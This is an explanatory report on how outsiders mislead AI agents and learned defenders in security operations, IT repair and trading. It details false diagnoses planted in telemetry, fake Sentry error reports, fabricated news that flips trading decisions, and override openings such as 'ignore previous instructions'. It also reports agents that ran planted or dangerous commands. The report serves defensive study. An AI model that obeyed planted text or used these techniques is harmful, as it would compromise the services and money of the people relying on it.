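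An attacker may also want to exhaust the analysts. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a 2026 presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON, lists decoy investigations among the effects an attacker can cause by writing to log fields. An earlier study, *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), trained an artificial attacker to generate alerts against a learned system that decides which alerts people should inspect. In the study's model, a learned defender can use inspection policies that remain effective against any such attacker.

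### Defenders trained by trial and error

The closest measurements of provoked errors come from *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) trained defenders this way for an emulated network of 100 machines and 172 links. An intruder spreads from machine to machine toward a critical server. At each step the defender reads which machines are compromised and may isolate one machine, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing. It earns reward for keeping the server safe and as many machines as possible connected to it. Without interference, the defenders learned to save the server and keep 92 machines connected in one version of the network and 82 in the other.

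The attacker then falsified readings during training, so that the defender saw some healthy machines as compromised and some compromised ones as healthy. Let *s′* be the true state of the network, *a′* the best action in that state, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the defender's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. The attacker looks for the false readings δ that make the best action look worst:

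δ* = arg min<sub>δ</sub> *Q*(*s′* + δ, *a′*)

The attacker could not see the defender's *Q*, so it trained a substitute on the part of the network it had mapped, which was at most 51 machines. The false readings also worked against defenders trained with a different algorithm, so keeping the model secret gave little protection.

In the strongest version, the attacker falsified up to four readings per step, chosen from ten machines, and the intruder took the critical server in almost 100 percent of runs. Ordinary errors did far less harm. The defender's sensors already missed 10 percent of compromised machines, and Han and colleagues report that a miss rate of up to 25 percent made no obvious difference. A test that used only random sensor faults would therefore have made the defender look robust.

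Their countermeasure reverses the attacker's search. For each reading, the defender looks for corrections that make its preferred action look better, and trains on the corrected version. With this training, the server was compromised in under 30 percent of runs on average, and the countermeasure did little harm when there was no attack. But the defender has to search through every machine at every step, which slows training considerably.

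This may not carry over well to real networks. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) argues that attackers could not realistically alter a defender's readings directly. They would have to work out which actions on machines they already control would make working sensors report the misleading readings they want. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that developers usually train such defenders in simulators, because a defender that learned from its mistakes on a live network would disrupt it. Outsiders cannot normally reach the simulator, so Han and colleagues' attack would need either a defender that keeps learning after installation or a way into the developer's own systems. Simulators bring a different weakness, since a defender gets no practice with anything the simulator leaves out.

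### A closed list of actions

Koutidis and colleagues assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, so they restrict what the model can do. Their system lets a language model read incidents and propose a response, but only from a short list: block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script the operators prepared. The model fills in the target, such as an address. Conventional software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then builds the command from a template. A planted message can therefore influence which listed action the model chooses and its target, but it cannot make the system run the attacker's own commands.

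A filter in front of the model adds a second layer of defense. It uses a separate language-model call to check whether a log merely describes an attack or contains instructions to the reader. Koutidis and colleagues tested it on 200 hostile texts placed in realistic logs and on 1,000 harmless log lines. Adding the filter raised detection of the hostile texts from 25.0 to 94.5 percent and wrongly stopped one harmless line.

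The 94.5 percent applies mainly to requests for harmful content, because three quarters of the hostile samples came unmodified from public collections of such requests. Only ten of the 200 imitated a system message, the method that worked best elsewhere. The filter caught all ten, but that is a small sample. In Shah's tests, filters from Google and Microsoft missed at least 31 of 32 commands planted in logs, although they caught the same commands outside the log format.

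When the filter stops a log, the model never sees it, and the software that runs the filter returns a standard refusal instead. The macOS malware was designed to cause this outcome, so an intruder could add an obvious injection to a log to keep the model from analyzing it. The organization has to send stopped logs to a person, but an attacker can then produce them in bulk.

In a live exercise with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. It proposed 36 blocks of the right address in response to repeated password guessing. For a malicious program, it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected the command. It should have disabled the user of a stolen account, but proposed four address blocks instead. Koutidis and colleagues count this case as contained because blocking an address is on the list. The blocks would have done little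 harm, but the thief could have kept using the account from another address. The system was set to require approval for every action, so it carried out none of the 41.

The format check does not verify that an action has the right target. In the web shop example, the payment provider's address is valid, and blocking it is a permitted action. The filter also checks each request separately, so it could miss an instruction that an attacker spreads over several log lines. Koutidis and colleagues suggest the design for power grids and factories but have not tested it on industrial equipment.

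The filter also makes calls too slow for uses such as approving logins as they happen. It raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When a smaller model screened the logs first, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection dropped to 58.0 percent.

### The argument from speed

The case for autonomous defense rests largely on the need to respond quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, official guidance from 2026, warns that attackers use AI to find weaknesses sooner and exploit them faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. It recommends more automation, including machine-speed responses to several incidents at once. Ghanem's examples of actions that cannot wait for a person include slowing a burst of logins with stolen passwords and cutting off a machine that is sending out company data.

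The guidance gives no figures for the speed of attacks, and the evidence Ghanem cites is indirect. In a 2016 contest, automated systems found, exploited and repaired flaws within seconds. A language-model agent exploited most of a set of publicly known flaws when given a written description of each, but only a small fraction without the descriptions. These results support the claim that the time between a flaw's publication and its first use is shrinking, but they don't establish how often a real intruder finishes before a competent analyst could have stepped in. A company needs to know that before it removes the analyst.

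The Australian Signals Directorate advises that people approve high-impact actions and that autonomous ones be limited to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible." Koutidis and colleagues' list includes deleting a file, which would not be reversible unless a backup exists. Ghanem likewise has a responsible person define in advance what the machine may do at speed. Blocking an address with automatic expiry would qualify, but isolating a production machine would qualify only if the organization has tested a way to restore it automatically.

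A simple calculation shows why the answer differs from one target to the next. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *H* the harm that immediate action prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *D* the damage if the alert is false. Acting at once is worth it when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose immediate action against a real intruder saves $100,000. If isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $2,000, the defender should act whenever *p*, the probability that the intruder is real, is above about 2 percent. If blocking the payment provider by mistake costs $60,000, the defender should wait for a person unless *p* is above 37.5 percent.

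Companies usually estimate *p* from past alerts, but that estimate is as unreliable against a deliberate attacker as the login model's false-alarm rate. If 90 percent of past alerts of one kind were genuine, the defender would keep acting on that figure even after an outsider had learned to trigger false ones about the payment provider.

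## IT operations: repair agents misled by telemetry

IT operations is the work of keeping an organization's computer services running. When a web shop's checkout fails, an on-call engineer must find the cause and fix it, perhaps by restarting a program, undoing a recent change or adding servers. Companies are handing parts of this job to AI agents. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that these agents help smaller teams find the causes of failures and install fixes faster.

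A repair agent needs more authority than a system that sorts alerts, because repairing a service means changing it. Like a security team, it reads text that strangers wrote, but engineers looking for a bad setting have less reason than security analysts to expect an attacker in their records. Research on repair agents had generally assumed that telemetry was trustworthy. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested that assumption in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, released in August 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026.

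### From alert to repair

Besides logs, a repair agent reads measurements, such as errors per minute, and traces, which follow one request through all the programs that handled it. A web shop may consist of a dozen or more programs that call one another. Monitoring tools collect this data and raise an alert when a measurement crosses a limit or looks unusual.

The alert starts the agent and gives it a first clue. The agent then queries the telemetry over several rounds, choosing each query based on the earlier answers. If errors have risen, it might check memory use, then the web server's logs, then the traces of some failed requests. Once it settles on a cause, it submits a diagnosis and a proposed repair. An engineer may carry out the repair by hand, or an agent may do so through a command line. Some agents also start when a user files a complaint, or inspect the system on a schedule.

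Outsiders can write into this telemetry much as they can into security logs. A dependable way is to send a request that is bound to fail, because an error record is of little use unless it includes the input that caused the error. Anyone can do this, even though outsiders cannot edit old records or choose what the software logs.

### A diagnosis written by a stranger

Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who can use only the public side of the service and does not know which model the agent runs on or which inputs the service logs. The attacker first finds out what software the service uses, which many servers reveal to anyone who connects. The attacker then writes a short text that blames a burst of errors on a plausible cause, such as a web server too old for the current encryption settings. The text also recommends a repair that fits this cause but would leave the system open to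 attack, such as upgrading the server from a software source that the attacker controls.

An automated tool then explores the website, lists the places that accept input, and sends faulty requests with the text in every field it can change. This works without advance knowledge of which fields the service will log. The tool also requests pages that do not exist. On a test version of a social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text.

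The errors also set off the alert, so the same requests plant the false diagnosis and start the agent that will read it. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the agent first checked measurements of network errors, lost data and memory use. It then opened the web server's log and found an error about an unregistered user, with the attacker's diagnosis and repair where the username should have been. The agent submitted both as its own conclusion.

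### Advice instead of orders

The planted diagnosis gives the agent a ready-made answer to its existing task, which is to explain the errors and propose a repair. An ordinary prompt injection is meant to replace that task with the attacker's. Pasquini and colleagues call the method *adversarial reward-hacking*. Reward hacking, like the specification gaming described earlier, means satisfying a goal by a shortcut, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

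The planted diagnosis is closer to false evidence than to prompt injection, although it also recommends a repair, as an injected instruction might. An agent that refuses every order in a log could still believe that the web server is out of date and work out a harmful upgrade. Better judgment should help more here than it does against faked logins, because a faked login looks like a real one, while no legitimate username contains repair advice.

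### The 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, on three test applications: a social network, a web shop and a hotel booking service. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious software source, returning a program to an old version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An alert started the agent when more than 100 requests failed within a minute.

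The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90 percent of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Web shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Malicious software source | 88% |
| | Weaker security setting | 88% |
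| | Old version with known flaws | 93% |

The hotel service was the hardest target because the only telemetry an outsider could write to was traces of web addresses, which replace spaces and many other characters with codes and so garbled the attacker's text. The study's breakdown of failures lists 13 failed runs out of 60 for the hotel service, which would put the attack's success rate there at 78 percent. In the web shop, the tool produced only about five or six tainted records per hundred requests, but the attack still succeeded in 92 percent of runs because the agent needs to read only one such record.

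Another model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The 90 percent is the share of trials in which the agent proposed the attacker's harmful repair. It does not measure how often an attacker would take over a service, which depends on the agent or an engineer carrying out the repair. The applications also had no real faults that the agent could have diagnosed instead of the planted one.

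The trials used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, both old by the standards of late 2026. Pasquini and colleagues note that the more advanced model more often noticed that the planted text did not belong in the log. Even so, GPT-4.1 in the Flash design adopted the harmful repair in 82.2 percent of trials. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment with current models.

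The researchers also tested whether ordinary prompt injection worked as well. They kept the delivery method and the recommended repair, but replaced the false diagnosis with ten well-known openings, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. They tried each one three times on the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, where their own attack had worked best, and none succeeded. In about half of the runs the agent recognized that somebody was attacking the service, and in most of the others it ignored the text.

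About 30 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 10 percent. The openings were also crude, and several asked the agent to play a character without rules, a request that is out of place in a server log. None cited a company procedure, the form of command that GPT-4o followed in Shah's tests. The comparison shows that a false diagnosis works better than a crude order, but a well-disguised order might have done better.

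Prompt-injection detectors gave little protection against the false diagnosis. Those from Microsoft and Meta flagged none of the planted texts, and a third, DataSentinel, flagged 15 percent. When the stronger model inspected the three applications on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, it still adopted the harmful repair in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why a false repair convinces a reviewer

In the run on the social network, the planted text named the web server as the cause but did not give its version. The agent looked up the version and added it to the diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents do this, and argue that it makes the false fix more credible to engineers and software that reviews proposed repairs.

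A reviewer is likely to check whatever is quickest to verify. The version number is correct and the errors happened, but the claim that this version caused them is false and takes much longer to test. The reviewer may also never see the strange username, because the agent has restated its contents as an ordinary diagnosis. The researchers did not show engineers these proposals, so it is unknown how many would have approved them.

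The harmful repair could even appear to work, because the attacker's requests caused the errors and the errors end when the requests stop. If the attacker stops just after the upgrade, anyone who checks the error rate will conclude that the upgrade was right. Such checks do help against ordinary faults. *SREGym* (2026), which tests agents on running services with deliberately introduced faults, reports that agents repaired between 40.4 and 78.5 percent of the faults. Unrelated disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis but affected repairs less, because agents tended to notice when their first idea had failed. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance it was investigating. A planted diagnosis might distract an agent from a real fault in the same way.

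### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defense, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. Before the agent starts work, operators run the attack tool against their own service with a harmless marker word in place of the false diagnosis. They then search all the telemetry for that word to find where outsiders can write. A language model produces a pattern for each type of record that contains the word, and ordinary software uses these patterns to separate the outsider's text from the rest. Among the three test applications, the social network needed 84 patterns, the hotel service 12 and the shop 132.

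While the agent works, the software replaces the part the outsider supplied with a neutral label, such as "User 12," and passes on the rest, including the time and the type of error. The same content always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can read the original records.

The defense relies on three properties of telemetry:

- A service produces a fixed set of record types, which its operators can list before they install the agent.
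- Most records have a regular structure, so software can take them apart and replace only some of the contents.
- Text from users contributes little to diagnosing a failure, so the agent can do without it.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defense in place, none succeeded. However, the attacks came from the researchers' own tool, which the defense had also used to find the fields it needed to protect, so they were unlikely to reach a field that the search had missed. An attacker who explores the service by hand, or who knows about the defense, would be a harder test.

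If the search misses a field, the attacker's text in that field reaches the agent unchanged. The search could miss a recently added feature or a form that appears only after a purchase. Some records may also have no regular structure for a pattern to match. Generated patterns can be wrong, so the researchers recommend that people check them. Operators have an advantage in this search because they can read the service's source code, which outsiders usually cannot. The defense does not cover other routes to the agent, such as a malicious tool.

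It also does not change the numbers, so an attacker can still send thousands of failing requests and the agent will see the errors rise. Without the planted text, the attacker can no longer suggest a particular software source, but might still provoke a needless restart or get the company to pay for extra servers. The trials did not cover this kind of manipulation.

The researchers checked the third property by giving an agent twelve ordinary repair tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defense and 17 of 36 with it. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not have revealed a drop in performance. All twelve tasks involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what visitors type. A checkout that crashes only when a customer's name contains an unusual character would be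 a better test, because the label would hide that character from the agent.

### Newer models and harmless logs

Shah's April 2026 tests of debugging agents included newer models, but the planted texts were commands presented as fixes rather than full diagnoses. Shah counted how often each model issued the planted command and how often it issued other dangerous commands, and also ran the same models on harmless logs. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

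| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in almost a fifth of trials. It issued none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attacker as with one. Some of the harmless logs described completed repairs, which a model might repeat. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, which can misclassify some commands.

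Another model, Devstral 2, justified running a planted command by saying that the logs documented the resolution. Pasquini and colleagues' attack exploits the same trust in written records.

When Shah told the models to investigate and report without carrying out fixes, Llama 3.3 70B still issued the planted command in 30 percent of trials, but no other model exceeded 2 percent. That instruction would help less against a false diagnosis, because an agent that runs no commands can still recommend the attacker's repair to an engineer. Shah's count of commands would not include such recommendations.

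### How much commercial agents may change

Commercial repair agents differ widely in what they are allowed to do. The cloud provider AWS gives its DevOps Agent tools that can read logs and other records but cannot change anything beyond opening tickets and support cases. With these tools alone, a repair planted by an attacker could reach an engineer only as a recommendation. Customers can also connect their own tools, which may lack these limits. AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that the connected data is trustworthy, which is difficult for a public website because its logs contain whatever visitors type.

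Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can take any action available through the command line of Azure, the company's cloud service, if it has the necessary permissions. Customers choose whether the agent asks before changing infrastructure or acts immediately. Microsoft recommends having it ask first during incidents in production systems, but its documentation lists the autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans. In an earlier version, the default was to ask, and an agent-wide setting prevented any plan from being more autonomous unless an administrator changed that setting. In the later version, the setting applies only to plans without a mode of their own.

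Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then turning on autonomous mode for the patterns that staff consistently approve. This is a sensible way to learn how the agent handles ordinary failures, but it provides no evidence about planted diagnoses unless someone attacks the service during those weeks.

### Attacks on working products

The security company Tenable found that an outsider could use a web request to plant instructions in Google Cloud logs. When a customer asked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist about the logs, the assistant followed those instructions. The customer could see the planted text only by opening additional details. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

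The closest case to an attack on a working repair agent involves coding assistants. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Tenet Security used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that lets anyone submit a report. Tenet submitted fake errors containing text that looked like Sentry's own advice for fixing them. When developers asked their assistants to fix outstanding errors, the assistants fetched the reports and ran Tenet's code with the developers' access permissions.

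Tenet found 2,388 organizations open to this attack, tested it against more than 100, and reported an 85 percent success rate. The test code was harmless. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says one affected company was a Fortune 100 technology firm. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that assistants ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry declined to change the underlying design, which it called "technically not defensible," and added a filter for one string. Tenet sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results. But it tested real companies' assistants in 2026, which makes it hard to dismiss Pasquini and colleagues' findings as a weakness of old models.

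*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a repair agent that read poisoned telemetry and ended up running ransomware on a coffee company's servers. This appears to be a demonstration staged by a security vendor rather than a crime. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a malicious outsider using telemetry to mislead a repair agent in a production service. One reason may be that few such agents act on their own, as Zhao and colleagues' audit suggests.

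A victim could mistake such an attack for an ordinary bad repair, since the agent would have answered a real alert with a plausible upgrade. To find the planted text, investigators would need a record of what the agent had read before making its diagnosis. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides diagnosis into four stages and records each one, so investigators can find the stage that went wrong and rerun the work from there with a correction.

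## Finance: automated trades, payments and fraud checks

A bank often cannot recover an instant payment, and a broker will not cancel a completed trade because the customer's software misread the news, whereas engineers can usually undo a bad repair once they notice it. Finance also has longer experience with letting learned models make decisions. Banks have used them to screen card payments since the 1990s, because shops need an answer within seconds and staff could not check every payment.

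### What the systems decide

| Decision | What the system reads | What an outsider can write or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening: approve, hold or block a payment | Amount, payee, device, location, earlier payments | Most details of the outsider's own payments |
| Credit: lend or refuse, and at what price | The application, bank records, past debts | The application and, over months, the account history behind it |
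| Trading: buy, sell or hold | Prices, company reports, news, social media | Posts and fake press releases |
| Payments: whom to pay, and when | Invoices, orders, shop pages, the owner's instructions | Invoices and shop pages |

One automated financial decision often triggers others without a person in between. Zeng and colleagues describe chains in which a model's output blocks a payment or rebalances a portfolio, and the outcome later becomes training data. Banks can also train a fraud model together without exchanging customer records, because each bank shares only the adjustments to the model that it computes from its own data. The survey lists several ways for a participant to send corrupted adjustments that resemble everyone else's, so an attacker inside one bank could weaken the model that all of them use.

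### Testing a fraud model from outside

Whenever a bank approves or declines a payment, the payer learns something about the bank's fraud model. A thief with stolen cards can use this to search for payments the model will approve. Suppose the model decides based on the amount alone and declines every payment above a limit between $0 and $6,400. The thief can find the limit to within $100 in six tries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. A real model also uses the payee, the device and the time of day, and the bank may cancel a card after a declined payment, so a thief needs more tries and more cards.

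A thief can avoid most of those tries by practicing on a substitute model. Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested such attacks in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), using records from real banks. Between 60 and 100 percent of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the bank's system helped attackers little unless they knew all of it, so a bank gains little by keeping only some of the details secret. The amounts involved also matter, because a model that forces thieves to keep payments small limits the loss even when it misses the fraud.

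Credit models are harder to probe because every application leaves a record and lenders notice repeated ones. But US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for refusal. Honest applicants need that information, and a fraudster can use it to improve the next application under a different invented identity. Zeng and colleagues also cover deepfakes that defeat identity checks at account opening, which would let a fraudster start again under a new name.

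### Trading agents for ordinary customers

In 2026 several brokers began letting ordinary customers hand trading over to agents. The US broker Public (2026) started its rollout on 31 March. A customer describes a plan in plain language, checks the software's interpretation, and activates the plan. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, the agent then trades without prior notice or confirmation, and nobody can reverse the trades. Public says its agents only follow the customer's plan and do not choose a strategy. That leaves an attacker less to influence, but a plan may depend on outside news, which the company does not verify and customers use at their own risk.

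On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to agents that customers bring from elsewhere. These agents trade from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. Robinhood does not supervise or audit them, and the customer bears all the risk of their orders. The company also introduced a virtual credit card that agents can use to shop, up to a limit the customer may set. Customers can choose whether to approve each purchase.

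In late September Robinhood announced its own trading agent, built into its app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood (2026) promised it only "soon" to eligible US customers. The agent asks for approval before each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Customers can also pay $8 a month for a data feed that tracks emerging stories about stocks in "social chatter," which anyone with a social media account can contribute to.

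By then, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents. The company also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but they include price lookups, so the number of trades is unknown.

When Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its version on 1 June, clients still had to approve every trade. The company has since added a mode without that step, described in its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. Clients qualify by passing a 12-question test or by approving at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks. Approving ten ordinary trades does not show a client how the agent would handle fabricated news, and the trial period that Microsoft suggests for repair agents has the same weakness. The account's limits offer more protection, because the agent can spend only the cash set aside for it and cannot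 borrow, sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) or buy penny stocks. However, disconnecting the agent does not automatically cancel pending orders.

An agent that trades without approval does not fit L4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, because L4 covers only reversible actions. A separate account caps what one customer can lose, but not the combined effect on the market if thousands of agents make the same mistake.

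### A false tweet and a forgotten program

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136 billion of market value within three minutes, roughly 1 percent of the total. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes, but anyone who had sold at the bottom still took a loss.

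Programs that traded on headlines probably contributed to the fall, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many such programs were running that day. The $136 billion is the value lost across all of the affected companies' shares, including those whose owners did nothing, rather than the amount traded.

Automated trading can also fail without an attacker. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began using new software, but its technicians had failed to install it on one of eight servers. A setting meant for the new software activated an old, unused program on that server. The old program no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

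Knight's software did not use machine learning, and anyone could have found the fault by reading the code. The loss grew because the program could trade at full speed with no overall limit. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. A limit on total purchases, enforced outside the trading program, could have contained the loss even if nobody understood its cause. The same limit would work equally well for a machine-learning system that an attacker had deceived.

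### Fabricated news instead of a stolen account

The 2013 attackers needed control of an account that traders trusted. Wang and Saxena tested what an attacker could do to a trading agent just by posting in public, without access to the agent or knowledge of which model it uses.

The agent was a short program built around GPT-4o mini. It received price data and news about one stock, followed price trends, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. The researchers first recorded its decision on ordinary news, then added a short text and ran it again. With *m* for the market data, *x* for the ordinary news, *A* for the added text and π₀ for the original decision, the attack success rate over *R* runs is

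ASR = (1/*R*) Σ<sub>*r*</sub> 1[π<sub>*r*</sub>(*m*, *x* + *A*) ≠ π₀(*m*, *x*)]

The bracket equals 1 if the agent's action or the number of shares differs from the original decision, and 0 otherwise. An attack that stops a purchase therefore counts as a success, even if the attacker wanted a sale. The study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks.

| Text added to the news | Changed the decision |
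|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same conclusion from several apparent sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that the mood has turned, without facts | 50.7% |
| **All fabricated information** | **61.7%** |
| **All prompt injections** | **13.8%** |

Two of the false reports, each about 30 words long, changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. The decision never changed in 150 runs without added text, so these results are not due to chance.

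Fabricated news, which is false evidence, succeeded more often than prompt injection. This resembles Pasquini and colleagues' finding that a false diagnosis worked where crude orders failed. Wang and Saxena's figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because a quarter of the injections tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Excluding those, prompt injection succeeded 16.2 percent of the time.

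An attacker can often choose the direction of the trade. In separate tests with invented events, such as a takeover rumor, 87 percent of the 543 changed decisions became the purchase or sale the attacker wanted. Most of the others were purchases canceled after bad news, which also suited the attacker. The effect of invented indicators depended on the agent's original plan. They changed 91 percent of decisions to hold but only 12 percent of decisions to buy, perhaps because real indicators already supported the planned purchases.

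In another test, Wang and Saxena kept the false claim but changed its wording. The report of the arrest worked every time when it named a source and sounded urgent, but failed every time when they removed either the source or the urgent wording. They tested only one report about one stock, with five runs for each wording, so the result shows that such cues can be decisive but not how often they are. It offers little help to defenders, since a liar can easily name a source, and a filter that removed urgent reports with named sources would hide real breaking news.

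False news about a different company changed the agent's decision only 7 percent of the time on average. But mixing a false report with as many as 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken the report's effect. Those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the report, so the test does not show what would happen if the company issued a denial.

The researchers simulated a simple agent. They chose GPT-4o mini, an old, inexpensive model, because news loses its trading value quickly and slower models cost more. Robinhood's customers can choose much newer models. The simulated agent could not search for confirmation. The researchers also placed the false text directly in its news, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a post into the agent's feed.

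The main tests also made the attacks harder by labeling the false text as adversarial. In a smaller test, the labeled texts had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same material changed 46 percent of its decisions when the researchers presented it as an ordinary headline at the top of the news. Across the four models in that test, the unlabeled material changed 46 to 72 percent of decisions. The researchers had picked the twelve invented reports that worked best on their original agent, so a typical false report would probably be less effective.

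### Larger models, debates and hierarchies

Larger models gave only partial protection. Five strong attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time against GPT-4o mini, 44 percent against the larger GPT-4o, and 45 percent against GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-4o detected that invented indicators contradicted the real ones it was given, but false facts still changed 93 percent of its decisions. The false facts did not change GPT-5's decisions on two stocks it did not hold, but they often reversed its decisions on three that it did.

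Wang and Saxena also divided the decision among several agents, all based on the same feed.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to a coordinator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

The debate failed because the analysts talked one another into an apparent consensus, and the trader followed it. With a coordinator, the false story still got into the analysts' reports, but the coordinator compared it with the other assessments and passed on a more cautious summary. The trader usually did not act on the false story.

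The 9 percent comes from eight stocks, with one example of each kind of attack and five runs per example. The researchers checked whether this arrangement simply traded less and found that, on ordinary news, it made the same decisions as the single agent. They did not test it on true reports of sudden events. A genuine arrest would reach the coordinator in the same form as a false one, so the arrangement might also ignore news the customer would want it to act on. That risk would often be acceptable to a long-term investor, but less so to someone who bought the agent to react quickly.

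The researchers also reduced the risk with a simpler change, telling the single agent to trade conservatively. Attacks then changed 28 percent of its decisions, compared with 70 percent in aggressive mode. The benefit varied by stock. In conservative mode, no attack succeeded on three stocks that the agent would have left alone, but 70 percent succeeded on two that it was about to buy.

### Ten thousand accounts reading one feed

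In a two-month simulation on historical prices, each false report that made the agent buy led it to commit about $16,000. The account held $10,000 of the customer's money and could borrow another $10,000. If one post deceives *N* such accounts, and each commits *V* dollars in the same direction, the total is *N* × *V*. For 10,000 accounts, that comes to

10,000 × $16,000 = $160 million

Errors largely cancel out when they have no common cause. If each of the 10,000 agents erred independently and was equally likely to buy or sell, the typical imbalance would be about √*N* × *V*, or 100 × $16,000 = $1.6 million. If they all act on the same false report, the combined error is about a hundred times larger, even though no single agent is less accurate.

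The $160 million figure applies only to false good news. After bad news, an agent that cannot sell short can sell only the shares it owns, and most customers will not own the stock. The total also depends on how much each account can borrow. Under Interactive Brokers' rules, an account with $10,000 could commit only its own cash, so 10,000 such accounts using the same 80 percent of their funds would commit $80 million.

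The effect on prices would depend on the stock and how quickly the purchases were made. On an ordinary day, investors trade billions of dollars of shares in a company like Apple, so $160 million spread over several hours would barely move the price. The same purchases made within a few seconds could use up the shares on offer near the current price and push the price up sharply. For a small company with $5 million of shares traded a day, $160 million is 32 days of trading.

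Other traders could amplify the rise, since some programs buy whatever is going up. Others would dampen it by selling at the inflated price, especially those who know that the report is false. US exchanges also pause trading in a stock for five minutes after an extreme move, which gives the company time to issue a denial. The agents would not all act at once, because some customers have to approve each trade and some agents check the news only once a day. Wang and Saxena did not simulate how the agents' purchases would affect prices, so their study does not show how many deceived accounts it would take to disrupt a market.

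Customers who judge the agent by its profits might not notice an attack. In the simulation, a single false report changed the final value of an account by little more than $100 on average. A repeated campaign of false good news left the average account $1,309 richer despite larger losses along the way, mainly because one of the six stocks rose steeply.

To profit, an attacker would need to buy the stock first and sell to the agents at the higher price. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that criminals already do something similar, using stolen logins of brokers' representatives to drive up the prices of small companies' shares and thinly traded options. If enough trading agents read social media, a false post might produce the same purchases without a stolen password.

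### Whom regulators hold responsible

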